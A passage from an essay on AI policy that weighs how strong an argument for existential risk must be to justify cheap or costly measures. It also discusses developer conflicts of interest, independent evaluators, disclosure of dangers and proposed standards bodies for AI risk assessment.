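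The costs of cheap measures add up, so people who agree on the original measure may disagree about how many more to adopt. If each measure costs 2 and halves the remaining risk, someone who starts at 1% should stop after two, while someone who starts at 50% should adopt seven. Agreement on the original measure also depends on how well it works. If it cut the risk by only a twentieth, it would be worth its cost only for someone who put the risk above 4%, and the person at 1% would reject it. Jones's spending result also depends on an untested guess about effectiveness.

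Thorstad argues that the unprecedented international concern about existential risk from AI needs "a correspondingly strong argument". He cites as examples of this concern the British government's 2023 summit, a Californian bill, and the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received in 2024 for work on existential risk. He thinks the argument from power-seeking is not strong enough to justify it.

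He is right about expensive policies. Justifying the measure that costs 100 takes an argument that makes a risk of about 20% believable, and showing that catastrophe is possible isn't enough. But the measure that costs 2 requires a risk of only 0.4%, which a fairly weak argument might support. The more a policy costs, the stronger the argument for it must be, so a summit requires a weaker argument than a ban does. The argument required also depends on the harm the policy addresses. For example, a developer can assess cyber attacks under SB 53 without accepting any argument about machines seeking power.

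Thorstad adds that doubts about AI risk strengthen the case for spending on poverty, health or climate change instead. For a funder, comparing an AI measure with these alternatives is a stricter test than checking whether its benefits exceed its cost. If 2 units spent on health would bring benefits worth 6, the AI measure is the better use of the money only if the initial risk exceeds 1.2%, so the person who estimates that risk at 1% should choose health.

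Carlsmith's report came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Thorstad lists among the organisations that devote significant resources to existential risk from AI. A funder could use Carlsmith's chain of steps to look for the one where a grant would reduce the risk most. But his total of 5% is not enough to rank grants, because it doesn't include how much each grant would change the probability of any step. We also can't infer from the report's existence that its figures decided where any money went.

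### Who builds the model and who checks it

Developers know most about their own systems, but they also gain from a low estimate of the risk. They can get one without lying by choosing the end of each input's range that lowers the result. If a model multiplies three inputs, each uncertain by a factor of two, these choices give an estimate one-eighth of the central one, even though each input is defensible on its own. Competition makes such choices more tempting.

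Some participants at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues wanted developers to build at least the basic risk models, and wanted outside evaluators to be free to challenge or extend them using independent information. They also warned that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. Jackson and colleagues suggest studying random assignment of evaluators, which would stop a company from choosing a lenient one.

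The EU code already calls for outside evaluators who don't depend financially on the developer. But it exempts models that are similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe. If an early search finds nobody qualified, the developer may also proceed without outside evaluators, but must allow for the extra uncertainty. OpenAI says its own process includes possible review by an internal advisory group and oversight by a committee of its foundation's board. These bodies may catch mistakes, but they are not independent of the company.

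Outsiders can check a model only if they can see it, but a full account of the easiest route to a pathogen would help attackers. Workshop participants therefore favoured sharing a model's general findings widely and giving detailed scenarios, parameters and parts of its structure only to trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before they have fixed it, and a neutral body to collect reports. NASA runs such a body for aviation because airlines hesitated to share data with their regulator.

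Most of these institutions do not exist yet. OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules, which Lehane (2026) describes as "capability-based" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed an earlier OpenAI proposal and found that it was far more specific about overriding other laws than about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing.

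Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. That could make their assessments easier to compare, but all three companies would benefit from lenient standards. Some workshop participants preferred a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of many independent models. They also noted that the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. A similar panel for AI would face that pressure from companies as well, so it would need to publish the full range of its members' estimates, including those its sponsors disliked.
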